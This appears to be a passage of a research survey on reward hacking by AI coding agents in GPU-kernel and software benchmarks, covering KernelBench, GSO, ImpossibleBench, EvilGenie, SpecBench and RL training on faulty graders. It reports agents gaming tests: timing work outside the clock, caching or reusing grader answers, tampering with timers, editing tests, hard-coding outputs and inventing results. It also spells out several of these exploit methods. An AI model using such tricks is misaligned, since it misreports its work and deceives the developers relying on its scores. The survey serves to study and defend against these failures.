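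*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 250 tasks. The goal of each is to write a faster replacement for a reference implementation in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The harness compares the two programs' outputs on five sets of random numbers. It then runs each program three times as a warm-up and averages 100 timed runs. The fast<sub>p</sub> score is the share of tasks on which the replacement is correct and more than *p* times as fast as the reference.

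To see whether five inputs were enough, Ouyang and colleagues tested 100 generated kernels on both five and 100 inputs. The 50 kernels that passed all five also passed all 100, and the 19 that returned wrong values failed every time. More inputs of the same kind would therefore have added little, but the researchers did not try other kinds.

### Work outside the timed interval

The main processor hands work to the GPU and continues without waiting for the result. If the harness stops the clock before the GPU has finished, even a slow kernel looks fast. The GPU can also work through several queues, called streams, so a kernel can look fast by running in one stream while the harness times another. *KernelBench v0.1*, an update by the benchmark's makers at Stanford Scaling Intelligence, lists this among the common exploits.

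NVIDIA researchers built a benchmark of 235 GPU tasks, ran an AI agent on it, and flagged 14.5% of the agent's submissions for reward hacking (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026, *SOL-ExecBench*). Some submissions moved work to background threads or to streams that were not timed. One used a feature that records a series of GPU operations and replays them later. It ran the calculation during the recording step and filled the output with correct results, but it did not record the calculation, so the harness timed replays that did nothing. A programmer could make this mistake by accident, so the faulty timing alone does not show that the agent intended to cheat.

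Making the timer wait for every stream to finish would close the gap. Lin and colleagues went further and banned extra streams, which also rules out some legitimate ways to run operations concurrently. They considered this acceptable because large AI kernels usually gain little from such concurrency.

### Results kept from another run

Averaging many runs reduces noise, but it lets a program calculate the answer once and return the stored result afterwards. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes kernels that returned stored results from the second iteration on and still passed the correctness checks. The researchers added rules against such caching to every agent's prompt. These rules may discourage caching, but changing the input on each run would detect it.

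Lin and colleagues copy the inputs to a new memory address before each timed run, because some submissions had recognized repeated inputs by their addresses. The copies contain the same values, though, so a program could still recognize them by checking a few numbers.

A submission can also reuse the grader's own answer, which KernelBench left in the GPU's memory. When the submission reserves memory for its output, it may receive the block that holds this answer and pass without computing anything. Stanford Scaling Intelligence also lists this trick.

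Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, corrected its results in February 2025 after announcing that its AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes GPU kernels, could make PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times faster. Outsiders failed to reproduce the gains, and Sakana then acknowledged that the system had used a memory exploit to avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). Sakana's longer statement, reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, credits a reader who tested the kernels, apologizes, and promises a revised paper. Sakana also strengthened its harness.

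The published kernels remained in use. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its results with Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels, but screens the kernels first. For each task, the researchers took the fastest kernel marked correct. If it exploited the test or merely called PyTorch, they rejected it and checked the next fastest.

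### Changes to the timer or the code it measures

A submission can tamper with a timer that runs in the same process. In SOL-ExecBench, some submissions replaced the function that calculates elapsed time. The harness now checks that its timing functions still have their original memory addresses before and after each run.

METR reported similar behavior in June 2025. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a broader set of mostly software tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in all 21 runs. METR thought a likely reason for the difference was that o3 could read the whole scoring function in RE-Bench. In a task to speed up a GPU kernel, o3's program searched the running harness for the correct answer the grader had already calculated and returned it. The program also disabled the function that makes the clock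 wait for the GPU to finish.

An agent can change which code is timed without tampering with the timer. In GSO, a benchmark of speed improvements to real codebases, o3 had to speed up part of the numerical library NumPy. It added a file that Python runs automatically at startup. The file removed the benchmark's copy of NumPy from the search path, loaded another copy already on the machine and inserted o3's own functions. Shetty and Jain (2025) point out in *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them* that the harness therefore never timed the code o3 was supposed to improve.

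### How often agents cheat on GSO

GSO's reference solution is an expert's optimization. A patch succeeds if it passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of the expert's speedup. The best agents succeeded on fewer than 5% of tasks when *GSO* (2025) appeared.

Shetty and Jain looked for cheating by giving GPT-5 the tests, the expert's patch and the agent's patch, and taking the majority of several independent verdicts. They classified an average of 30% of attempts by recent models as reward hacks. Hacks that passed the correctness tests made up 18% of attempts, and those that also met the speed threshold made up 1% to 5%.

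Even that remainder can matter when scores are low. If an agent scores 10% and 2 of those percentage points come from hacks, a fifth of its score is false. GSO now offers a leaderboard column that removes detected hacks, and in the 2025 comparison removing them moved o3 from second to sixth.

Shetty and Jain tuned the detector by checking hundreds of its detections by hand. That helps reduce false alarms but cannot show how many hacks the detector missed. Their category of hacks is also broad. In one task, a program had to recognize when a list of row numbers was consecutive, to fetch the rows quickly as a block. Claude Sonnet 4.5's patch checked only the first, middle and last numbers. For rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4, it would return row 3 instead of row 7. The tests included no such list, so the patch was a false pass, but the error could come from a careless optimization as easily as from an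 attempt to exploit the tests.

GPT-5 handled another NumPy task by building a table of the exponential function's values for all 65,536 possible 16-bit floating-point inputs. Other number types still used the original function. The patch counts as a hack because it replaced NumPy's public function with a special case that matched the tests, while the expert had improved the underlying operation. Precomputed tables are an ordinary programming technique, however, and Shetty and Jain acknowledge that the boundary between hacks and legitimate optimizations can be surprisingly ambiguous.

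### Counts met without their purpose

Some kernel benchmarks require a submission to contain a custom kernel, since otherwise it could call the existing library. A check that only looks for a kernel in the code is easy to satisfy. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) gives examples of the model writing a kernel but never running it, running it and ignoring the result, or using it only to copy the finished output. The researchers traced which parts of each program could run and had a language model review the code.

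Benchmarks that ask a model to write tests often grade those tests by line coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run. But a test can run every line without checking any result.

Mutation score, the share of a program's mutants (altered copies) that the tests reject, is a stricter measure. Take this leap-year function:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
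```

Suppose one mutant reverses the divisible-by-four condition, another treats every year divisible by four as a leap year, and a third never treats a century year as a leap year. The table compares three sets of tests.

| Tests | Line coverage | Mutants rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Call the function for 2024 and ignore the result | 100% | 0 of 3 |
| Require 2024 to be a leap year | 100% | 1 of 3 |
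| Also require 2000 to be one and 1900 not to be | 100% | 3 of 3 |

Yu, Cao and colleagues found the same pattern on real projects with their tests for SWE-bench Verified. Tests aimed at mutants lowered agents' scores more than tests aimed at lines not yet run. The comparison favors the mutants somewhat, because the researchers selected mutants that the original tests had missed. Still, it supports the view that running a line is much easier than checking what it does.

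A test can get a perfect mutation score without checking anything about leap years if it reads the function's source code and fails whenever a character has changed. A grader can prevent this by hiding the source from the tests or by requiring them to accept a correct function written differently. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so a score below 100% may not mean that the tests are missing anything.

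### Fast answers that are wrong

A speed score means little if the correctness check accepts a program that has skipped the calculation. ReLU is a common operation in neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. KernelBench's test for it used only numbers from 0 to 1, for which the right output is the same as the input. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5's kernel returned the input untouched if it had the exact dimensions used in the test, and performed the calculation otherwise. The reported speedup on the test was 374 times.

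Changing the signs of the input numbers exposed this kernel, though testing more sizes would not have. Zhang and colleagues run each kernel on the original inputs, on larger and smaller versions of them, and on their negatives.

A short calculation would also have shown that the 374-fold speedup was implausible. The input has about 1.6 billion four-byte numbers, so reading them all and writing the results moves about 12.9 gigabytes. The GPU can move 4.8 terabytes a second, so this takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. For the speedup to be genuine, PyTorch would have had to take at least a second. Stanford Scaling Intelligence gives about 7 milliseconds for its enlarged ReLU task on a GPU with less memory bandwidth.

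Harnesses must tolerate small differences between outputs because GPUs round numbers and may add them in a different order. But if every correct output lies between −0.01 and 0.01 and the tolerance is 0.01, a program that returns only zeros will pass. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) describes removing or changing weak KernelBench tasks. According to Stanford, METR's filters removed 43 tasks, including some with outputs this small and some whose results barely changed with the input.

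*The FM Agent* (2025) reduced the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001, but a strict tolerance can reject sound kernels. When Zhang and colleagues tightened theirs from 0.001 to 0.0001, the share of single-operation tasks that GPT-5.5 solved correctly fell from 99% to 83%. Many of the excluded kernels were slow, so this change alone raised the model's average speed on solved tasks from 0.90 to 1.25 times PyTorch's.

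Averaging can hide large errors even from a fairly strict check. In one task, Kimi K2.6's kernel multiplied about a billion numbers by the wrong values. It still passed the check on all four kinds of input because the task returned only the average of the results, which hardly changed when both sets of values were random. The kernel ran 8.3 times as fast as the reference.

### Slow references and constant answers

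In a speed benchmark, the reference solution supplies both the correct output and the time to beat. In one KernelBench task, the reference multiplies a full matrix that is zero outside its diagonal by a second matrix. Scaling each row of the second matrix by the corresponding diagonal entry gives the same result. A kernel that did this produced the correct output 51 times as fast as the reference. The speedup was real, but a competent programmer could have got most of it by rewriting the PyTorch code.

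Lange, Sun and colleagues found this task while reviewing KernelBench for Sakana (*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, 2025). When they excluded tasks with inefficient references, nearly constant outputs and similar faults, their system's average speedup fell from 3.13 to 1.49 times. Many of the excluded tasks had a slow reference, so the fall doesn't measure cheating alone.

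Zhang and colleagues removed three tasks whose correct output is zero for every input. GPT-5.5 had detected this and written programs that return zeros, for speedups of 34 to 235 times. Correctness tests could not reject these programs because their output was correct.

A setting can also make a good reference slow. NVIDIA GPUs can multiply matrices much faster at slightly lower precision, and PyTorch users can turn this mode on with one line of code, but KernelBench left it off. With the mode on and the stricter correctness tests in place, GPT-5.5's average fell from 1.43 to 0.88 times PyTorch's speed. On tasks that combine several operations, the faster reference accounted for nearly all of the drop. It lowered the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the stricter tests lowered it further to 0.85.

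The models were tested in May 2026 and wrote each kernel without feedback from the compiler or timer, so these results probably understate what current agents can do. GPT-5.5 reached 1.63 times PyTorch's speed on the combined operations in a lower-precision format for which PyTorch already used the fast hardware. A kernel can also gain speed by using more memory, and 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels raised peak memory use.

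### Speed benchmarks in 2026

The harness for SOL-ExecBench takes several steps to make its timings reliable. It fixes the GPU's clock speed, runs one job at a time and keeps each submission in its own process. Each measurement has 10 warm-up runs followed by 50 timed runs, and the harness repeats it three times. Before every timed run, it clears the GPU's cache, a small fast memory that might otherwise hold data from the previous run. It also checks correctness on several random inputs.

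These controls are harder to apply to whole repositories, where other software can affect the running time. Chen, Sun and colleagues warn in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* that unstable running times and differences in scoring rules can distort the results of GSO and two similar benchmarks. They replayed the reference patches, which is a useful check because a patch that does not reliably reproduce its own speedup is a poor standard for judging other solutions.

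SOL-ExecBench also compares each kernel with the shortest time that the hardware allows. If *T* is the kernel's time, *B* the time of an optimized baseline and *L* the hardware limit, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{B-L}{(T-L)+(B-L)}$$

With a limit of 50 microseconds and a baseline of 100, a kernel that takes 100 scores 0.5, one that takes 75 scores 0.67, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. If a kernel beats the limit, either the limit is wrong or the kernel has skipped work, so the researchers investigate. This check cannot detect a shortcut if the kernel is still slower than the limit. The score also reflects how far a kernel is from the hardware limit, which speedup does not. In NVIDIA's tests, speedup over PyTorch had almost no correlation with that distance (*r* = 0.10), and some kernels were ten times as fast as PyTorch but still took more than ten times as long as the limit.

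A benchmark can also time the whole application. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) installs each kernel in software that serves a language model, then measures how long users wait for the first piece of text and for each later piece. It runs the timer and the accuracy check in separate processes. Later steps use the kernel's output thousands of times on changing data, so a kernel that returns a stored result is unlikely to pass. Timing the whole application is less sensitive to changes in a single kernel. If a kernel takes 5% of the total time, making it twice as fast reduces the total by only 2.5%.

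*CANN Bench* (2026), which covers Huawei's Ascend processors, includes defenses against cheating in its specification, so they apply to every submission from the start. Someone usually still has to read the fastest programs. In SOL-ExecBench, a language model screens all submissions, and a person reviews any that might become a new baseline.

Reviewers can disagree about which kernels are hacks. Zhang and colleagues had two models examine 453 kernels that had passed the stricter tests and beaten PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six, and the researchers judged four to be hacks. One of the four calculates running products along a row of numbers and stops when the product reaches zero, leaving the rest of the output as zeros. Any finite number multiplied by zero is zero, so this kernel gives the right answer unless the row contains an infinity or an invalid value.

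## Experiments that tempt agents to cheat the tests

Researchers who look for cheating in existing runs have to decide whether a program was a hack, a careless mistake or a legitimate shortcut. They can remove some of this doubt by designing tasks with a known way to cheat and counting how often an agent uses it.

### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong et al., 2025) gives agents tasks whose tests contradict the task description, so a program can pass only by violating the description. The tasks come from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and Claude Sonnet 4 altered their tests. In the "one-off" version, one expected value is wrong. For example, a test that required `f(2)` to be 4 now requires 5. In the "conflicting" version, the original test stays and a second one requires a different value, so `f(2)` has to be both 4 and 5.

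For SWE-bench, the researchers ran the altered tests on the gold patch and on an empty patch, and dropped any task where either patch passed. LiveCodeBench has no standard solutions, so they did not check its tasks this way.

Agents could read and edit the tests. They had up to ten submissions and, after each failed one, learned which tests had failed. Their instructions were to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. The cheating rate is the share of tasks an agent passed. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, it was 76% for GPT-5, 70% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 54% for Claude Opus 4.1, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 39% for o3. On the one-off contest problems, GPT-5's rate was 2.9%.

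The agents used four methods. Some edited the tests. Some wrote special cases for the tested inputs, like the program that accepted only 383 as a Woodall number. Some counted the calls to a function so that it could return different answers for the same input. Others redefined equality. In one Django task, for example, an error code had to equal two different strings, so GPT-5 wrapped the error code in a class that counts as equal to any string. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 made substantial use of all four methods.

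Some of these cheats were open. For example, an altered scikit-learn test required a copy of a class to be a different object from the original, although copying a class in Python returns the same object. Claude Sonnet 3.7 fixed the actual bug, worked out that the test was wrong, reversed the assertion and mentioned the change in its summary. It disobeyed an explicit instruction, but a programmer without that instruction might reasonably have done the same.

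An agent can pass a conflicting task only by editing the test or using a trick, because no ordinary function returns both 4 and 5 for the same input. Passing a one-off task is less certain evidence of cheating. An altered test that the gold patch fails contradicts the original developer's solution, but it may not contradict the issue, because SWE-bench issues leave many details open. GPT-5 still passed 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, so ambiguity cannot account for most of its cheating.

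### Instructions, test access and a way out

Zhong and colleagues tried four sets of instructions on the conflicting contest problems. With the two loosest, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time. With the strictest, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. The instructions did not significantly change scores on the original problems.

All four versions included a rule against modifying the tests, so that rule cannot explain the drop. The loosest version also required the model to pass all the tests, which contradicted the instruction to follow the description. Removing that requirement still left both rates above 85%. The strictest version added instructions to examine the tests critically, stop if the model found a flawed one, and not tailor the code to pass.

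Instructions mattered less on the SWE-bench tasks. A looser prompt raised GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting version from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%. Letting agents end a run by asking for human help had a larger effect on OpenAI's models, lowering GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on the original tasks and prevented agents from editing the tests. This helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1 that cheat mainly by editing, but agents can still read the tests and write special cases for them. Allowing several submissions raised the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on the conflicting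 tasks from 33% to 38%.

### Solvable problems with editable tests

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) studied cheating on tasks that agents could mostly solve honestly. They took 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems and put each in a folder with a solution file, a testing script and most of the tests. Agents had ten minutes and could change any file. The researchers held out 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents.

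Nine of the problems were ambiguous, with tests that rejected valid answers or broke the problem's rules. In one, any pair of numbers that meets a condition is a valid answer. For the input 1, every pair whose second number is 1 is correct, but the test accepts only 20250126 and 1. An agent has almost no chance of passing unless it copies that answer from the test file or edits the file.

| Agent | Hard-coded answers, 145 clear problems | Heuristic solutions, 145 clear problems | Hard-coded answers, 9 ambiguous problems |
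|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 44.4% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.1% | 20.7% | 33.3% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 0% | 22.2% |

A heuristic solution attempts the problem but doesn't solve it in general. One of Claude Code's programs solved small cases correctly and printed 0 for all larger ones, since most of the large tests probably had that answer. Gabor and colleagues classed such programs as misaligned behavior but not as reward hacking. Counting them as hacks would have raised Claude Code's reward hacking rate on clear problems from 2.1% to 22.8%.

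The study also compared three ways to detect hacks. An AI judge read the problem and the final program, held-out tests flagged programs that passed only the visible tests, and a file check flagged changes to the testing files. On clear problems, GPT-5 as the judge raised one false alarm and missed no known hacks, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors. But the comparison included only 12 confirmed hacks, and the researchers did not read every program that all three methods had cleared.

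Held-out tests did not reliably identify hacks. Fourteen programs passed the visible tests and failed at least one held-out test. Seven were hacks and three were heuristic solutions, but the other four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every test. Some hard-coded programs failed the visible tests, so the held-out tests could not single them out. The file check found one edit by Gemini, though its program was correct. It also found several cases in which Gemini deleted the test files after passing.

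The held-out tests did better for someone who wants only a trustworthy score. The only reward hack on a clear problem that passed all of them was Gemini's program, which was correct.

### Visible and held-out tests on large programs

Contest programs are short enough for a judge to read in full. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, tested agents on 30 much larger tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the held-out tests combine features. For a database, a visible test might join two tables or group some rows, while a held-out test does both in one query. A reference solution passes both sets. The measure of reward hacking is the difference between the two pass rates:

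$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}$$

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests regardless of which model they used, but their held-out scores varied widely. According to the abstract, the gap between visible and held-out scores grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The body of the paper gives 27 points and says this is for the 90th percentile, so the figure describes the worst runs, not the typical one. Code size explains only about a fifth of the variation (*R*² = 0.21).

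The most blatant hack came from Codex, which had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, GCC, and stored their outputs in a table of about 2,900 lines. Its own "compiler" computed a fingerprint of the source code, looked up the stored output and produced a program that printed it. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software directing the run kept several versions and favored the one with the highest score on the visible tests, so it selected the table. Selecting by visible test score can therefore make the final result a cheat even when only one of several attempts cheated.

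Such exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature and the pieces did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, partly because its grouping code could not find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate, but the difference still counts as a 65-point reward hacking gap.

Honest mistakes can produce a gap. Suppose that every feature works alone, but any two features have a 10% chance of failing together. A held-out test with three features involves three pairs. If the pairs fail independently, the program passes with probability 0.9³, or about 73%. The gap is then 27 points without any cheating. Larger programs have more features that need to work together, so honest mistakes could also make the gap grow with program size.

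The researchers then added combined-feature tests to the visible set. The gap on the database task fell from 35 to 9 points, which suggests that the agents could do the work when the visible tests checked for it. The gap rose by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. It is a good measure of how far visible tests overstate a program's quality, but it doesn't reliably indicate cheating.

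### Shortcuts in longer tasks

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) detects cheating from the agent's actions rather than its score. Its tasks include cleaning data, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged files, each in up to six steps. Fixed rules are used to search the record of commands and file changes for six kinds of exploit, such as tampering with the grader, skipping required steps or reading leaked answers. A manual check of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs found three false alarms and no missed exploits.

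The prompt instructs agents to complete the task and doesn't mention cheating. In one run, o3 had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain identifiers. It found a file in the task folder that already listed them and copied the list. This counts as leakage under the rules, though nobody had told o3 to avoid the file, and a human programmer might have assumed the file was there to be used. A run by DeepSeek-R1-Zero is harder to excuse, because it was supposed to train a model and report its accuracy but instead invented plausible figures and submitted an empty model file.

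The table gives exploit rates for six of the benchmark's 13 models, both on the standard tasks and on harder versions that offer the same shortcuts but take more work to solve honestly.

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
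| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The two DeepSeek models share an architecture and their initial training. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero further by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, while V3's later training relied mainly on examples. The difference in exploit rates suggests that the later training matters, but the models' training also differed in other ways.

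All 13 models cheated more on the harder tasks, although the increases for the two models that started at zero were too small to be significant on their own. Securing the environment reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% and barely changed the share of tasks solved. The security measures included protecting the grader's files, removing access to leaked information and checking each step.

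Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests more recent models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. The tracker's reward hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models tested, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) reports 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

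These figures include more than cheating on code tests. According to Faisal, the definition also covers crossing a forbidden boundary or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared, and it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that models cannot train on them, which also prevents outsiders from checking how it classified each case.

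### How reliably can a judge detect cheating?

EvilGenie's judges had an easy task, since each read a short program and a precise problem statement. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, introduce a harder test called TRACE. It has 517 records of coding sessions, 268 with a hack and 249 without. The hacks fall into 54 categories, from altered tests to manipulated time limits.

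Judges read the records either one at a time or in groups of up to ten, where they could compare suspicious sessions with normal ones. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 63% on groups and 45% on single records. Hacks were easier to recognize in groups with a larger share of clean records. All the models had more trouble recognizing hacks that depend on what the code is meant to do than hacks visible in its form.

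The paper describes the 63% as the share of hacks that GPT-5.2 detected, but its "Detection Rate" is a macro F1 score, which does not establish that share. F1 combines the share of a detector's alarms that are right with the share of real cases it catches, and macro F1 averages this score over the hacked and clean classes. On TRACE's mix of records, a detector that raised no false alarms but caught only 35% of the hacks would also score 63%, and random guessing would score about 50%.

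TRACE's records are also synthetic. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them, with instructions to make the hacks subtle, and three software engineers reviewed them. Real cheating may be more obvious. But ImpossibleBench, which used real attempts, also found detection harder on larger projects. AI monitors flagged 86% to 89% of cheats on contest problems and 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* plants shortcuts and uses software instead of a judge to detect when an agent takes one. This detection is reliable for the planted shortcuts, but not for any others the agent finds.

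### Do more capable models cheat more?

ImpossibleBench found that stronger models generally cheated more, while SpecBench found larger gaps for weaker ones. Much of this disagreement could come from how the two papers measured cheating. ImpossibleBench counts only successful cheats, so it understates cheating by weak models that try to trick the tests and fail. SpecBench counts every failure to combine features, so it overstates cheating by weak models that make honest mistakes.

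The Reward Hacking Benchmark largely avoids both problems by recording what agents did. Its exploit rates show no simple relationship with ability. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks, but their exploit rates were 0% and 11.8%, respectively. EvilGenie also found no significant overall trend in cheating over time, although rates fell among Anthropic's reasoning models. Gabor and colleagues warn that newer models may cheat only when problems are harder.

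Gray Swan's results from late 2026 fit the view that training matters more than ability. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the strongest public models. Grok 4.7 cheated at more than 60 times the rate of GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer can evidently build a very capable model that seldom takes these particular shortcuts.

### Does it help to forbid cheating?

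Telling models not to cheat usually reduces cheating but does not stop it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Without a warning, models cheated in 33.0% of runs, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than they had without a warning. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the test infrastructure.

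ImpossibleBench suggests one reason why some instructions work better than others. When a test is impossible, an agent told to stop and report the problem has an acceptable way to finish, while an agent told only not to edit tests does not. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.1 used the option to stop much less.

Other signals about what is acceptable can lead agents to cheat despite their usual caution. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, and still 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat.

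### From an invented temptation to an ordinary benchmark

The table shows results for GPT-5. The last row is METR's figure for its own research and software tasks, as Gabor and colleagues report it.

| Setting | GPT-5's cheating rate |
|---|---|
| Conflicting contest tests, loose instructions | 92% |
| One-off SWE-bench tests, strict instructions | 76% |
| Conflicting SWE-bench tests, strict instructions | 54% |
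| The same, with the option to ask for help | 9% |
| Conflicting contest tests, strict instructions | 1% |
| Ambiguous contest problems in EvilGenie | 44% (4 of 9) |
| Clear contest problems in EvilGenie | 0.7% |
| METR's RE-Bench and HCAST | 2.3% |

No single number from this list describes GPT-5's tendency to cheat. Which of two models cheats more can also depend on the setting. o3 cheated less often than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on ImpossibleBench's one-off SWE-bench tasks (39% against 70%), but three times as often as Sonnet on the Reward Hacking Benchmark (11.8% against 3.9%).

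Some tasks in ordinary benchmarks, such as the flipt task in SWE-Bench Pro, also have tests that contradict their instructions, so the impossible tasks are not entirely artificial. But SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro hide the tests that decide the grade, and hiding tests nearly eliminated successful cheating in ImpossibleBench. The 76% is therefore weak evidence of how much of GPT-5's ordinary SWE-bench score is false. It is more relevant to a programmer who gives an agent a project containing a wrong test that the agent can see.

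Hidden tests also do not stop an agent from looking up a published fix, something none of the contest experiments allowed. On tasks where agents can search for answers, estimates of how often they cheat in ordinary runs disagree too. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of passes when the instructions did not forbid it, and contrasts this with a review by the US standards agency NIST, which found cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises. The two percentages have different denominators (passes and logs) and come from different runs. People confirmed each case NIST reported, but NIST warns that its review of old logs may have missed others.

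## What models learn when they are trained on faulty graders

Developers also use tests to train coding models, through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts many tasks, and the training software adjusts it to make passing attempts more likely. If the tests for a task accept a wrong program, training rewards the model for writing it.

### How a false pass becomes a habit

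In a typical setup, training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several programs for one task, often eight.
2. The harness runs the task's tests on each program.
3. Each program that passes gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
4. The training software changes the model's parameters to make programs with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely.

A common method, GRPO, sets the strength of the last step by comparing each program's reward *R* with the others in its group:

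$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

If one program in eight passes, its value of *A* is 2.65 and the other seven get −0.38. If that program is a false pass, training pushes the model toward a wrong answer and away from the other seven. If a correct program and a false pass are the only two in the group that pass, both get 1.73, so the update doesn't favor one over the other.

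Suppose that 1% of a model's programs for a task are correct, 2% are wrong but pass the tests, and each round of training multiplies the chance of every passing program by the same factor. By the time all its programs pass, a third are correct and two thirds are wrong. The model has improved from 1% to 33% correct, but mistakes it used to make 2% of the time are now most of its answers. Resampling from the original model until a program passes would also give a correct program only a third of the time.

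The outcome is worse if the tests also reject correct programs. On a task like the one from flipt, whose test requires a wrong answer, training would teach the model not to give the correct answer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which the average reward rises while correctness falls. It also proves that correctness sometimes cannot be determined even from the complete training record, so its proposed correction relies on separately checking some of the model's answers.

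### One if-statement per test

In an early example, van der Vleuten's master's thesis *Dr. Boot* (2023) trained CodeT5, a small coding model, partly on its own programs. The model wrote a program for each MBPP task, and the training set included the programs that passed and the reference solutions for tasks where the model failed. Van der Vleuten then trained a fresh copy of the original model on this set and repeated the process up to nine times. This method reinforces whatever passes but, unlike GRPO, does not push the model away from failures.

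MBPP's prompts normally include all three tests. When van der Vleuten left them in, the model began to write one if-statement per test. For the task about numbers and their reverses, such a program would return true for 73 and false for 70 and 23 without reversing any number. Van der Vleuten therefore showed the model only the first test but still required programs to pass all three.

APPS had a similar problem. Its prompts sometimes include example tests, and in 89 of 1,951 training problems these exactly matched the hidden tests. In many others, the examples differed from the hidden tests only in format. Van der Vleuten removed the examples from the training prompts.

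Hiding tests stops a model from copying the expected answers, but the tests can still reward a wrong program that the model writes by accident.

### How often training tests accept wrong patches

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 try to write patches that would pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving the issues. These tasks have the same form as many training tasks. The model could see the issue's text, the FAIL_TO_PASS tests, and the first 30 lines of the gold patch. Another model then wrote programs that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. A task counted as hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from the gold patch on at least one input.

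Claude Sonnet 5.5 later worked on the same tasks in three runs with the gold patch excerpt and three without it. The table gives averages for those runs.

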